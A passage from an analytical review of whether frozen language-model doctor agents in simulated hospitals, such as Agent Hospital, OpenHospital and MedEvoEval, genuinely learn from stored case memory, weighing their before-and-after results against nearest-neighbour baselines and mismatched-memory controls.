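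In the revised paper, Xu and colleagues also correct an earlier claim to have proved separately that ᾱ must stay clearly below 1 for structured rules. They now say that the proof needs a further condition, and that without it one has to measure ᾱ. The theorem still holds because it takes ᾱ as given, but it doesn't show whether a particular doctor agent has the problem.

The paper's worked example shows how much depends on the assumption. The task is to compute (a × b + c) mod p, the remainder after dividing by a prime *p*, where *c* is an unknown constant. One example reveals *c*, so a trained learner needs almost no data, while a frozen model that is bad at such arithmetic must store many question-answer pairs. But the trained learner is given the form of the rule in advance. If a current model is frozen and its prompt includes the same form and one example, it can work out *c* by subtraction,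 and the gap disappears without any change to the weights.

The comparison is also uneven on the training side. The theorem guarantees success for a learner that can find the right rule, but ordinary fine-tuning of a language model may not be able to find it. Xu and colleagues themselves cite research suggesting that fine-tuning mostly changes how a model accesses information it already contains, and they call for more targeted methods.

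The assumption about unseen combinations probably matters little in Agent Hospital, but the system deserves no credit for this. Its language model was very likely trained on the encyclopedia's medical knowledge already, and it can often reason about two diseases or drugs together without help. The theorem is more relevant to a newly approved drug or a hospital's own protocols, but a simulator that lacks this knowledge can't teach it either.

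Stored rules weaken the argument further, because a rule such as "both of these drugs raise potassium, so check the level when a patient takes them together" can help with a combination that nobody has recorded. Xu and colleagues write that new episodes enlarge the store but do not raise ᾱ, which is plausible for raw records of individual pairs but not true of experience bases in general. Elsewhere in the paper, they concede that a rule worked out in the prompt can raise ᾱ substantially.

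The "frozen novice" objection is right that the model is frozen, but the model is often not a novice. GPT-4, for example, did well on MedQA without treating any simulated patients. The objection fits better when the model starts out ignorant, and in that case it implies that notes will help only with cases similar to those on file. If reflection turns cases into useful general rules, the agent should also improve on less similar cases.

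### Records that do the work of memory

The opposing view is older than language models. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, and so counts as part of his mind. A doctor agent resembles Otto in that it searches its stored cases for every patient. Its weak point is the search, which may retrieve the wrong case.

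Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, take only the practical part of this idea. In an example from the psychologist Donald Norman, a shopping list replaces the hard task of recalling what to buy with the easier one of recognising it on paper, but doesn't enlarge anyone's memory. On this account, a note about ACE inhibitors changes the model's task from recalling a side effect to recognising that it fits the patient.

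In April 2026, the same month as the memo paper, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) gave the idea a mathematical form in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees some other observation came before it. In their example, a reader folds the corner of a page, and anyone who sees the fold knows that the page was once flat. They prove that if a history of observations contains an artifact, at least one entry can be removed without losing any information about what the agent will observe next.

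They then define what it means for an agent to move memory into its surroundings. An agent has done this if, with artifacts in view, it performs at a level that no agent of the same design and the same or smaller size can match once the artifacts are gone.

To test this, Martin and colleagues had simple programs learn to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. A program with 16 weights per action and the shortest path drawn on the floor earned more reward than one with 64 weights and no path. Even a random path or a few landmarks helped some of the programs. In another experiment, the program left a fading trail as it moved, which reduced the capacity it needed in at least one comparison.

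This is good evidence that outside records can replace some internal capacity, but weaker evidence about frozen doctor agents, because the programs on the grid learned by changing their weights. The trail only made that learning easier. Landmarks that the programs hadn't placed also helped, so this notion of external memory includes a textbook as well as a file of past patients.

Martin and colleagues do not discuss the memo paper, and nobody seems to have published a direct reply to it. The closest to an empirical answer is a robotics experiment in Tu's *Externalise the Memory* (2026). A simulated robot arm had to reach a cube, and a language model with a view of the scene directed its movements, using written lessons and pictures retrieved from its own past attempts. Tu then trained copies of the model on the resulting behaviour to test whether training would store the experience in the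 weights.

Training on memory-assisted behaviour, with the gist of the lessons included, raised the success rate by one percentage point over training on the actions alone, a difference well within chance. Giving one of the trained copies the stored lessons raised its success rate by 34 points without changing its weights. The original model, with the lessons but no extra training, succeeded 48% of the time, about as often as the trained copies did with the lessons. Tu suggests that training taught the copies an average correction to their movements, whereas retrieval supplied the correction for the particular situation.

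Tu registered the hypotheses in advance, but the 34-point comparison was exploratory. A related preregistered comparison gave 23 points. The test of the weights was too small to be conclusive, so Tu withdrew the claim that the memory had passed into them, without declaring it false. The training used only about a thousand successful steps. On a harder task, the benefit of retrieval fell to six points, which could be chance.

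Other results favor storing at least some experience in the model's weights. Xu and colleagues cite ParamMem, a system in which reflections stored in weights outperformed reflections stored as text, especially on unfamiliar types of question. Tu cites a study of agents that operate computer screens, which found that facts and procedures worked better in the prompt and lessons worked better in the weights. The best place for experience therefore seems to depend on what it contains and how the agent will use it, and neither side can settle the question by how it defines learning.

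### Four questions for the evidence

Experiments can answer four questions about the process, whatever it is called. One is whether performance rises with experience, which is Mitchell's test. Answering it requires running the same frozen model on the same tasks with an empty memory for comparison. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, ran such a comparison with simulated bank customers. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 24.8% of the tasks without memory and 39.7% when it could store lessons from corrections. But each task came up four times, so a lesson could help with the same task that had produced it.

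To test whether an agent's gains carry over to new kinds of case, Xu and colleagues propose teaching it concepts separately and then testing it on combinations it has never seen. They expect that a purely retrieval-based agent would not improve on this test, however long it practised. A medical version could show the agent some patients taking one drug and others taking a second, then test it on a patient taking both. Another shingles patient drawn from the same encyclopedia entry as earlier ones would be a much easier test.

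Results from other fields are mixed. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) reports that memory built on one set of questions did not reliably help on another. The memory often made the agent more cautious without improving its decisions. In *Spatial Memory Agent* (2026), memories from one test of spatial reasoning improved results on others, and memories written by one model helped a different model.

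Even a gain on new cases might come from more relevant text in the prompt, so a third question is whether past patients' cases help more than reference text of equal length. The survey *Learning to Remember* (2026) says that a memory system may merely have "supplied more convenient context to the base model". Jiang and colleagues add that researchers often test complex memory systems in settings where simpler retrieval would be enough.

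Tablan and colleagues partly made this comparison, because their agent without memory could already search about 700 policy documents. Adding memory made Mistral Large succeed 1.6 times as often when it learned only whether it had passed or failed, and 2.6 times as often when it also received the correct actions after a failure. Experience can evidently add something to a manual, at least when tasks recur. However, the agents with memory had extra text to read, and the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

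The last test is to remove the memory and see whether any of the gain remains. A frozen model will keep none of it, because its weights never change. The test is worth running when the weights do change, because training may not preserve the gain. Tu's trained copies were trained on memory-assisted behaviour and kept almost none of its benefit.

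## Before-and-after results from simulated hospitals

Agent Hospital's doctor agents got much better at treating simulated patients with practice. For the 2025 version, Li and colleagues let the agent in each of the 21 clinical departments practise on up to 20,000 patients and tested it on another 200. On average, the share of patients for whom the agents chose an acceptable medical test rose from 66.14% to 98.76%, and the share they diagnosed correctly rose from 76.98% to 95.31%. Across all 4,200 test patients, wrong diagnoses fell from about 970 to about 200, a difference that chance can't explain.

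None of the test patients' cases were used to build the case memory. Unless OpenAI changed the model between the two tests, the whole gain came from the retrieved text. By Mitchell's definition, the agents learned to diagnose simulated patients, though it is harder to say what they learned from the text.

The psychiatry agent chose an acceptable test for 47 of its 200 patients (23.5%) before practice and 199 (99.5%) after it. A model that can pass a licensing exam probably knows more psychiatry than the first score suggests. Few psychiatric diagnoses rest on a laboratory test, so the "correct" test may depend largely on what the encyclopedia entry lists. The agent would need only a handful of earlier cases to learn that.

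The 2024 experiments suggest the same thing. GPT-3.5 started below 40% on all three tasks, even though for diagnosis it was given the test results and only eight respiratory diseases to choose from. Without any memory, the same model answered 69% of the respiratory exam questions correctly. Exam questions have only four options, which accounts for some of the difference. But the program also accepted a diagnosis only if the disease's name matched exactly, and some of the official diagnoses were odd, like the chronic bronchitis that had lasted two weeks. Some of the rise to 95.6% probably came from learning the expected wording and the simulator's patterns from retrieved cases.

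For the 50,000-patient run in the respiratory department, Li and colleagues plotted the running totals of mistakes and stored rules. The slope of the mistakes curve, which is the current error rate, changed slightly around the time of the possible OpenAI update. They could have tested whether unhelpful rules caused the temporary dip in cardiology by deleting the rules written between 12,000 and 14,000 patients and rerunning the test, but they didn't. A small dip could also be noise, because with 200 test patients a score near 95% has a margin of error of about three points either way.

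### Practice patients and test patients from the same generator

The held-out patients were new only in a limited sense, because the same program generated them from the same encyclopedia entries as the practice patients. Before a doctor agent is tested on a patient with shingles, it has already seen about 1,200 practice cases that paraphrase the shingles entry.

A rough calculation shows what this density can do by itself. Suppose that one in 200 patients with a given disease resembles the new patient so closely that anyone would call them a match. If the agent has seen *m* patients with the disease, the chance that at least one of them matches is

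1 − (1 − 0.005)^m.

After 100 patients in a department with 16 diseases, *m* is about 6 and the chance is 3%. The chance rises to 27% after 1,000 patients and 99.8% after 20,000. The figure of one in 200 is invented, but with any similar figure the chance would still climb with practice and then level off, without any improvement in medical reasoning.

A program could exploit these matches without a language model. It would retrieve the three most similar past patients and give the diagnosis that most of them had, a method called a nearest-neighbour vote. If each neighbour has the right disease with probability *p*, independently of the others, at least two of the three have it with probability

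p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

For *p* = 0.87 this is 95%, about the same as the doctor agents' score after practice. Real neighbours aren't independent, since an unusual patient tends to have several wrong ones at once, so *p* would need to be somewhat higher for the vote to reach 95%. Choosing tests should be easier, at least where the simulator accepts several tests for the same disease.

With an empty memory, the vote could only guess, and it would be right about one time in sixteen, while the language model started at 77%. The vote might therefore improve far more steeply than the doctor agent, even though it has no medical knowledge and relies only on its files.

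Nobody appears to have run this vote on a doctor agent's simulated patients, although it would take little compute and could reuse the embeddings that the retriever already computes. The nearest evidence comes from DDXPlus, a collection of synthetic patients with 49 possible diagnoses. *DDxT* (2023) describes a neural network trained on these patients that reached a mean F1 score of 0.995, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. A trained network is more powerful than a vote, but its score shows that the patterns in such data almost determine the diagnosis.

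*StreamBench* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2024) used the same collection to test frozen models with a growing memory. The models diagnosed 1,764 patients one after another, and the program stored a case only if the diagnosis was right. Average accuracy over the whole sequence was 70.56%, compared with 52.85% for the models alone. But giving the models the same few correctly diagnosed examples for every patient raised accuracy to 60.98%, so nearly half of the gain didn't need a growing memory.

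Two other results suggest that the models relied heavily on the diagnoses attached to the stored cases. When the program also stored wrong answers and marked them as wrong, accuracy fell to 54.02%. When the three models took turns and shared one memory, accuracy rose to 83.50%. A model that always misses a certain disease never stores a case of it, but one of the others may. Wu and colleagues do not list a nearest-neighbour vote among the methods they compared.

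### When a model can beat the vote

*Beyond the Vote* (2026) makes the missing comparison, but on tabular data. It gave the same eight retrieved examples to four language models and to a vote that counted closer neighbours more. When four of the eight examples agreed, three of the models beat the vote, the best by 3.6 points. The vote beat every model when five, six or seven agreed, and there was almost no difference when all eight did.

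If this carries over to medicine, a doctor agent's language model is most useful for patients whose neighbours have different diagnoses. For example, influenza A and B cause much the same symptoms, so a patient with one will often retrieve patients with the other, but a single line in the test results can distinguish them. A language model, unlike cosine similarity, can give that line its proper weight. Yet in the 2024 experiments, the doctor agent did worst on influenza B in all three tasks, perhaps because it relied too much on the neighbours or because the invented test results were unclear.

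Language models sometimes copy. In an experiment in *Z-ICL* (2022), the prompt included an example identical to the question, labeled either correctly or incorrectly, and the models usually repeated that label. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on prompts in which a nearby example conflicted with a rule. About a third tended to copy the example's answer, a few showed no clear tendency, and the rest followed the rule. So we can't assume that a doctor agent only copies, and whether it does may change when its developers switch to another model.

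### The exam as a reply

Li and colleagues can reply that practice also raised the agent's accuracy on respiratory questions from MedQA. This is a good argument, because those questions didn't come from Agent Hospital's generator, and a vote among stored patients couldn't answer them, since the options change from one question to the next. The model can benefit from the memory only by reading the retrieved text and applying it to a different kind of problem.

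The 2024 results allow a closer look at where the gain came from. Besides the combination of patient rules and document quiz cases that scored 93.06%, Li and colleagues tested each part alone. Converted into correct answers out of 72, their percentages are:

| Retrieved text in the prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 62 |
| Rules from simulated patients | 57 | 65 |
| Quiz cases from documents | 59 | 66 |
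| Both | 61 | 67 |

(The published 79.39% for GPT-3.5 with rules alone doesn't correspond to a whole number of questions, and 57 is the closest.)

When the prompt contained no other retrieved text, rules from patients helped the agent answer four more questions correctly with GPT-3.5 and three more with GPT-4. When the agent already had the retrieved documents, the rules added two correct answers with GPT-3.5 and one with GPT-4. The 93.06% result is five questions better than plain GPT-4, and the documents alone could account for four of them.

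The last result depends on when Li and colleagues stopped. With rules from 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 patients, GPT-4 got 66, 64 and 65 questions right, no better than with documents alone. GPT-3.5 didn't beat its documents-only score with those rules either. Only the version they chose, with rules from 8,000 patients, beat the documents-only score. Their table of scores by number of patients makes the effect look larger because it starts from 62, the score with no memory, while the later scores also include the documents.

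A difference of one or two questions out of 72, in either direction, could easily be due to chance, though Li and colleagues suggest that the drop at 4,000 patients came from cases that differed from the exam questions and led to unhelpful rules. The results don't show whether simulated patients are useful or add nothing to a few pages of the Merck Manuals. The full exam doesn't settle this either, because the 2025 case base mixes simulated patients with material from the manuals.

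### OpenHospital and rarer matches

Another simulated hospital, Zhejiang University's *OpenHospital*, has much less repetition. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) criticize most earlier simulations for using "textbook" cases with clear symptoms. OpenHospital's patients have one of 583 diseases or one of 467 combinations of two diseases, and they reveal their symptoms only when a doctor agent asks about them. The hospital's 38 doctor agents work in 19 departments and can consult each other. After each case, an agent compares its tests, diagnosis and treatment with the correct ones and stores a reflection.

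Liu and colleagues generated 12,000 patient records and used 90% of them for practice, in 22 batches of about 500. Between the first batch and the last, diagnostic accuracy rose from 48.11% to 57.34%. Treatment scores, which a language model awarded, rose from 58.49% to 61.52%. The gain in diagnosis is about three times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance.

OpenHospital's gain is also half the size of Agent Hospital's gain of 18 points. OpenHospital has only about ten practice patients for each disease or combination, compared with Agent Hospital's 1,200, so close matches should be much rarer. That would explain the smaller gain if close matches produced most of Agent Hospital's gain. But the two systems also use different models, store different things and set different tasks, so this is only weak evidence.

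The largest change was in the choice of tests. The share of ordered tests that were on the correct list rose from 45.05% to 61.31%. This measure doesn't penalise an agent for leaving out a necessary test, so an agent can improve its score by ordering fewer tests. In Liu and colleagues' example, an agent first orders several irrelevant tests and later goes straight to three useful ones, which is a real improvement if the three are sufficient. By the end, the agents also processed 7.5% less text per batch, even though they had more reflections to draw on.

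All these results are measured against the first batch. Liu and colleagues don't report how the agents would have done on the last batch with an empty memory, so some of the rise could come from easier patients. They set aside a tenth of the records for testing but give scores only for the practice batches. Those scores are still a fair test on new cases if each batch consists of patients the agents haven't met. But the example follows "a specific patient case" from a wrong diagnosis in batch 1 to a correct one in batch 22, which raises doubt about whether the patients were always new. An agent that met the same patient twice could have a stored reflection that named the right diagnosis.

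### MedAgentSim and EvoPatient

*MedAgentSim* (Almansoori, Kumar and Cholakkal, 2025) used GPT-4o to convert exam questions, published medical cases and real hospital records into patients whom a doctor agent could question. The doctor agent also had to request each test result from a separate "measurement agent". The doctor agent's memory resembles Agent Hospital's. It stores the full conversation when the diagnosis is right, and a lesson when the agent corrects a wrong diagnosis on a second attempt.

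The baseline was Multi-Agent Clinic, a simpler simulation with the same kinds of agents. On simulated patients based on hospital records, Llama 3.3 scored 36.8% in the baseline and 79.5% in MedAgentSim. But MedAgentSim also has the model reason step by step and lets several doctor agents vote on the diagnosis. Almansoori and colleagues don't report how much the memory contributed to this result.

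A test on 106 simulated patients made from exam questions measured the effect of each component separately. Adding the memory raised Llama 3.3's accuracy from 59.4% to 65.1% (six more patients) and Mistral's from 47.2% to 51.9% (five more). The memory accounted for about a third of Llama's total gain of 16.1 points.

It is unclear how new these patients were to the agent. Almansoori and colleagues describe no separate practice set, so the memory presumably filled during the benchmark. In that case the agent had no stored cases to use on the first patients, and the six extra diagnoses may understate the benefit of a full memory. They may also overstate it if the agent got credit for second attempts. A plot of accuracy against the number of patients seen would have helped, particularly since the paper claims "progressive learning".

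The conference that accepted the paper published its reviews. One reviewer worried that errors in the memory could spread without clinical oversight. Another was concerned that a language model judged whether the diagnoses were right. Almansoori and colleagues replied that they had checked the model's judgments by hand and were planning a small pilot study with clinicians, but they didn't address the concern about errors in the memory. Zhu and colleagues call the transfer of skills from simulation to real clinics a critical challenge for all such systems.

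*LLMs Can Simulate Standardized Patients via Agent Coevolution* (Du, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduces EvoPatient, which aims instead to produce a convincing patient for human doctors to practise on. Patient agents based on real medical records talk to doctor agents. The patient agent stores good answers to reuse later, and the doctor agent does the same with sequences of questions that led to good conversations.

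Storing sequences from practice raised the quality score of the doctor agent's questions from 0.4010 to 0.4292, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nearly all of the gain came from a higher score for professionalism, which partly rewards medical terminology. When the agent also had a prepared pool of questions, practice lowered its overall score from 0.4942 to 0.4707. With both the pool and a detailed description of the doctor's role, practice raised the score from 0.5158 to 0.5667. Du and colleagues don't report diagnostic accuracy, so it isn't clear whether the better questions led to better diagnoses.

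The patient agent scored 0.8597 with the memory it had built through practice and 0.7300 with a library of 1,000 entries taken from existing doctor-patient dialogues. This gap may not show that practice can beat a larger collection of outside material, because the dialogues came from simulated interviews that focused on respiratory cases, while EvoPatient's patients had conditions such as appendicitis and cancer. The agent's own memory also included refined instructions on how to answer.

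Du and colleagues did test the patient agent on new diseases. After practising on 100 cases of nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat, it played patients with five other diseases and scored about 12% higher overall than without practice. These cases were new in a stronger sense than Agent Hospital's test patients. But the agent had mainly learned to talk like a patient and not give away the diagnosis, and those skills change little from one disease to another. If a doctor agent had seen only one kind of cancer, much less of what it learned would apply to other diseases.

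## Controlled tests with new cases and mismatched memories

A before-and-after result is easier to interpret if only the memory changes. *MedEvoEval*, by Hui Zhang of the Beijing Institute of Technology, comes closest to this among published evaluations of doctor agents. For each memory comparison, Zhang varied what the agent could retrieve and kept the language model, simulated patients, available tests and scoring rules the same.

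### An episode and its lesson cards

Zhang converted questions from the Chinese part of MedQA into 700 simulated outpatient visits. The doctor agent starts each visit with little more than the patient's complaint. It can ask the patient a question, order a test from a list, or end the visit with a diagnosis, the evidence for it and a treatment plan. It has ten attempts and may order at most three tests. In an invented example of the format, a 46-year-old woman has had chest discomfort on and off for two days. If the agent asks about exertion, she says it makes the pain worse. If the agent orders a troponin test, the result is "mildly elevated". The correct diagnosis is acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart.

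A second language model, the manager, has the correct answer. It grades the visit and writes short lesson cards for the case memory. A card from this visit might recommend asking about cardiac risk and ordering an ECG and a troponin test whenever exertion worsens chest discomfort. Other cards warn against mistakes. Each visit adds three records to the memory, and the program never deletes any.

Before each decision, the program retrieves the three most relevant cards with TF-IDF, an old method from text search. In its standard form, the weight of a word *t* in a text *d* is

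w(t, d) = tf(t, d) × log(N / df(t)),

where tf(t, d) is how often the word occurs in the text, *N* is the number of texts and df(t) is the number that contain the word. A rare word like "troponin" therefore counts for much more than "pain". TF-IDF compares words and not meanings, so a card about "dyspnoea" would not match a patient who says she is "breathless". The three cards typically add about 160 tokens, around a sixth of the prompt.

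The manager's total score for a visit is

S = 0.5 D + 0.3 E + 0.2 P,

where *D*, *E* and *P* rate the diagnosis, the evidence and the plan from 0 to 1. Strict accuracy is the share of visits with a fully correct diagnosis (D = 1). A composite called utility also subtracts the cost of getting there:

U = 0.6 S − 0.2 (T/10) − 0.1 (X/3) − 0.1 I.

*T* is the number of turns (questions, tests and failed attempts), *X* is the number of tests, and *I* is the share of tests that returned no result.

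### Familiar cases and new ones

The agent went through the same 500 cases in the same order four times, first without memory and then three times with a memory that started empty and carried over between passes. Zhang also tested it on 200 other cases, once without memory and once with everything it had stored.

| Cases and memory | Strict accuracy | Total score | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 cases, no memory | 9.2% | 0.246 | 6.13 |
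| Same 500, first pass with memory | 13.6% | 0.261 | 6.32 |
| Same 500, second pass with memory | 27.6% | 0.377 | 5.70 |
| Same 500, third pass with memory | 34.2% | 0.430 | 5.38 |
| 200 new cases, no memory | 26.0% | 0.335 | 6.65 |
| 200 new cases, memory from all three passes | 29.5% | 0.385 | 5.73 |

With the same memory, the number of correct diagnoses rose from 46 to 171 on the familiar cases and from 52 to 59 on the new cases. The increase on the new cases could easily be chance (corrected p = 0.71).

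The new cases were easier even without memory, for unclear reasons, so comparing gains is more informative than comparing accuracy levels. With memory, strict accuracy rose by 25 points on familiar cases and by 3.5 points on new ones. The 95% confidence interval for the gain on new cases runs from −3.5 to +10.5 points, so even its upper end is less than half the gain on familiar cases. The agent still got about 70% of the new diagnoses wrong, so it had plenty of room to improve.

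The simplest explanation is that the agent was mostly retrieving notes about the same patients. By the second pass with memory, every case already had three records, written by a model that had been given the answer. The simulated patient draws on the same facts each time, so the same distinctive words come up, and TF-IDF is well suited to finding them. Only 48 of the 500 visits in the first pass reached the passing score of 0.7, which also left plenty to correct. Like an agent in Reflexion, the doctor agent was retrying tasks it had failed, with notes on what went wrong.

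The timing of the gains supports this explanation. In the last 100 cases of the first pass with memory, the agent had between 1,200 and 1,500 records, and its total score was 0.021 higher than the no-memory agent's on the same cases. In the first 100 cases of the second pass, it had between 1,500 and 1,800 records, and its lead was 0.124. The memory had grown little, but the agent was now seeing patients it had seen before.

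Zhang also gave the same model, Qwen-Turbo, all the information about 80 of the cases at once. It diagnosed 28.8% of them correctly, compared with 10.0% when it had to ask questions and order tests. Lessons about what to ask should help close that gap, but the agent with memory scored higher than 28.8%, reaching 34.2% on the full set of 500 cases. This suggests that some cards pointed to the diagnosis itself. The comparison is rough because 80 cases is a small sample and another model, Kimi-K2.5, did worse with all the information than without it.

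The first pass with memory is a fairer test of general learning because almost every case was new to the agent (the 500 contain some repeated material). On that pass, the agent made 22 more correct diagnoses than without memory. In a separate experiment on a 500-case sequence, memory made little difference to the total score in the first 200 cases (0.230 with memory and 0.238 without), but the score was higher with memory in the last 200 (0.277 and 0.242). The agent may therefore learn something general, but slowly.

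In the middle 100 cases of that experiment, the score of the agent with memory jumped from 0.230 to 0.348. The score of the agent without memory also jumped, to 0.345, so the cases had become easier. Both agents have to be run because the first agent's increase would otherwise look like rapid learning.

### What carried over to new cases

On the 200 new cases, the agent with memory needed 0.915 fewer turns per visit (95% interval 0.54 to 1.29), and its utility was 0.048 higher (0.019 to 0.078). Of the seven outcomes, only these two remained significant after Holm's correction, which guards against false positives when researchers test several outcomes at once. The correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less than that number, and so on.

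The agent ordered about as many tests as before, so it saved turns mainly by asking roughly one fewer question. The shorter visits directly account for 0.018 of the gain in utility, so that gain is partly the same finding as the drop in turns. Most of the rest comes from the total score, which rose by 0.049, but this increase was not significant by itself after correction (p = 0.37). Still, the agent finished sooner without any sign of a worse diagnosis, which is a real but modest benefit.

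The agent kept writing cards during the test, as a hospital would probably allow. A patient late in the sequence could therefore benefit from cards about earlier test patients as well as from the 500 practice cases, so the result does not isolate the effect of practice.

The new cases also come from the same collection of exam questions as the practice cases, though they are probably more varied than Agent Hospital's test patients. That variety may be one reason the gain in diagnosis was much smaller here.

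### Lessons for the wrong patient

Besides lacking the lessons, an agent with an empty memory has a shorter prompt and no cards with advice to ask, test or finish. Any of these differences could change how it behaves, whether or not the cards contain useful medical information.

A mismatched memory separates these effects. The agent receives the same number of cards in the same format, but they don't fit the patient. The woman with chest discomfort might get cards about a rash, a sprained ankle and a child's fever. The total effect of memory then splits into two parts:

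relevant − none = (relevant − mismatched) + (mismatched − none).

The first bracket is the benefit of lessons that fit the patient, and the second is the effect of having any cards. Comparing relevant cards with an empty memory gives only the sum of the two. If mismatched cards helped as much as relevant ones, the agent would have gained nothing from the match between past and present patients, however large the total improvement.

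Zhang ran this test on 100 cases with a frozen memory, so the agent could not add cards along the way. The average total score was 0.393 with relevant cards and 0.330 with mismatched ones. This difference was not significant before correction for nine outcomes (p = 0.099) or after it (p = 0.52). Only the number of tests differed reliably, at 1.50 per visit with relevant cards and 1.22 with mismatched ones. Neither kind of card reliably improved any of the nine outcomes compared with having no memory.

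The extra tests show that the model acts on the cards' contents, presumably because relevant cards often name a suitable test, but they don't show that it diagnoses better as a result.

The results don't rule out a benefit from relevant cards either. The 95% interval for the difference in total score runs from −0.006 to 0.131, which includes both zero and a benefit twice as large as the one observed. Strict accuracy was 30% with relevant cards and 25% with mismatched ones, and the interval for that difference runs from −5 to +15 points. A true gain of ten correct diagnoses per hundred patients would matter a great deal to doctors, and it would be consistent with these results.

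A larger test, with about 250 cases, would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of 0.062 in total score, if that were the only outcome tested. Detecting a five-point difference in strict accuracy would take about 800 cases.

At face value, the averages are mildly encouraging for memory. The score with mismatched cards, 0.330, is close to the no-memory score on the 200 new cases, 0.335. The 100 cases were probably drawn from those 200, since the no-memory score on the original 500 was much lower. If the pattern held in a larger sample, the cards would help only when they fit the patient, as they should if they contain real medical lessons.

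The no-memory condition is also needed because mismatched cards can themselves hurt or help the agent's performance. They can mislead the agent, which makes relevant cards look more useful than they are. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) reports that poorly matched records can reduce performance on new tasks. Mismatched cards can also contain good general advice, such as not settling on a diagnosis too early, and then the comparison hides part of what the agent learned.

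### How far the results reach

The doctor model, Qwen-Turbo, was weak. On 80 shared cases without memory, it diagnosed 10.0% correctly, compared with 37.5% for GLM-5. A stronger model might need the cards less, or it might make better use of them. The simple retrieval method, TF-IDF, also limits the results. Its reliance on exact words probably helps with familiar patients, but it may understate what memory can do for new ones, since a method that matched meanings might find more useful cards for them.

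The model may also have seen some of the MedQA questions in training. This matters less when comparing two memories, since the model is the same in both cases, but it could leave less room for memory to improve the answers.

The scoring seems sound enough for these comparisons. The same model, Kimi-K2.5, wrote the cards and graded the visits, so the cards might have taught the agent to do what that model scores highly. But when Zhang had two other models regrade 100 of the new cases, the benefit in utility was 0.064 and 0.075, larger than the 0.047 from a repeat grading by Kimi-K2.5. Two physicians also graded 80 visits independently and mostly agreed with the automatic diagnosis grades.

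Zhang worked alone, and no independent replication seems to exist yet. The code, cases and records are public, so other researchers could repeat the mismatched test with a stronger model without building a new simulator.

### Similar tests in medicine

No other study of a medical agent appears to have tested deliberately mismatched lessons from the agent's own practice. In the nearest equivalent, *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, Chai and Zomorrodi (2025) gave three models worked examples from a medical textbook, the MSD Manual. The examples either resembled the patient's case or were picked at random. Similar examples did not consistently produce better results than random ones.

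With similar examples and some other prompting techniques, ChatGPT-4o's score for choosing tests rose from 30.8% to 50.7%, while its score for listing possible diagnoses fell from 71.1% to 56.0%. But the study had only 36 cases and drew its examples from about 11 of them, so even the most similar example may not have been very similar. This makes the study a weak test of whether similarity matters.

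In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 scored 81.4% on four-option MedQA questions with random examples and 82.3% with examples that clinicians chose. The clinicians chose one set for the whole exam, so the comparison tested the quality of the examples rather than their fit to each question.

*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) gave doctor agents a notebook that persisted from one patient to the next. Llama 3's accuracy nearly doubled, to 41.1%, while GPT-3.5 did worse with the notebook. Llama 3 also reached 41.1% without the notebook when prompted to reflect on its reasoning. The notebook may therefore have helped Llama 3 more by prompting it to reflect than by supplying notes on earlier patients.

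Better evidence of a benefit on new cases comes from radiology. *MedExpMem* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had frozen models practise on 6,228 published teaching cases and write notes on pairs of diseases they had confused. It then tested seven models on 227 cases from a later year, and all seven improved, by between 1.7 and 7.0 points. For the smallest model, the notes consistently corrected 8.4% of the diagnoses and consistently changed 1.3% from right to wrong.

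That is a clearer gain than Zhang found, perhaps because there were more practice cases and the notes were more specific. But the models had access to each case's expert discussion when they wrote their notes, so some of the benefit may come from the experts' explanations rather than the models' mistakes. Feng and colleagues didn't test the models with notes about the wrong pair of diseases.

An agent could also estimate the value of its lessons as it works. *Experience Makes Skillful* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical agent that rates each stored skill by the results of the cases in which it used that skill. The agent subtracts the recent average for the same type of task, so a skill isn't rated highly just because it applies to an easy type. But a skill used in the easier cases within a type will still look better than it is. Only running the same case with and without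 the skill would rule that out.

### Irrelevant text in driving and coding agents

Experiments outside medicine show that an empty-memory baseline can be misleading. *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?* (Jia and Li, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on merging a simulated car into traffic. The model avoided a collision in 51 of 100 runs without memory, and in 66 and 67 runs with two kinds of memory from practice drives. It avoided a collision in 80 runs when given irrelevant filler text as long as the longer memory prompt.

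The filler made the model brake more often in the first few seconds. A one-sentence instruction to drive defensively worked even better, leaving 98 runs free of collisions. When Jia and Li also required the car to keep up a reasonable speed, the success rate with the filler fell to 29%, below the 40% without memory, while the rate with the simpler of the two memories stayed at 67%. The choice of outcome therefore matters as much as the choice of control. A doctor agent that becomes more cautious might likewise order more tests, and look better or worse depending on how much the score penalizes each test.

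Irrelevant text does not always help. *VibeMemBench* (2026) gave three coding models a short passage about a woman cooking dumplings and a cat asleep on a sofa. They solved 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points fewer tasks than without it, a difference that could be due to chance. This control is looser than the driving study's because the passage was not matched to the length of the real memory. The tasks also differ. A driving agent that tends to go too fast can benefit from anything that slows it down, while a coding agent usually needs particular information. Diagnosis is probably more like coding in this respect, though a doctor agent that tends to stop too early might benefit from a general nudge to keep going.

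Jia and Li also replaced the eight practice drives behind their memories. With each of nine other sets of eight, both kinds of memory did worse than no memory. With 40 drives, the results were steadier but no better than without memory. Zhang's 500 practice cases should produce a more stable memory than eight drives. But all of Zhang's tests on new cases start from one set of practice cases, and the confidence intervals reflect only the choice of test cases, not the possibility that a different 500 patients could have left the agent with better or worse lessons.

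## Case memory built from real hospital records

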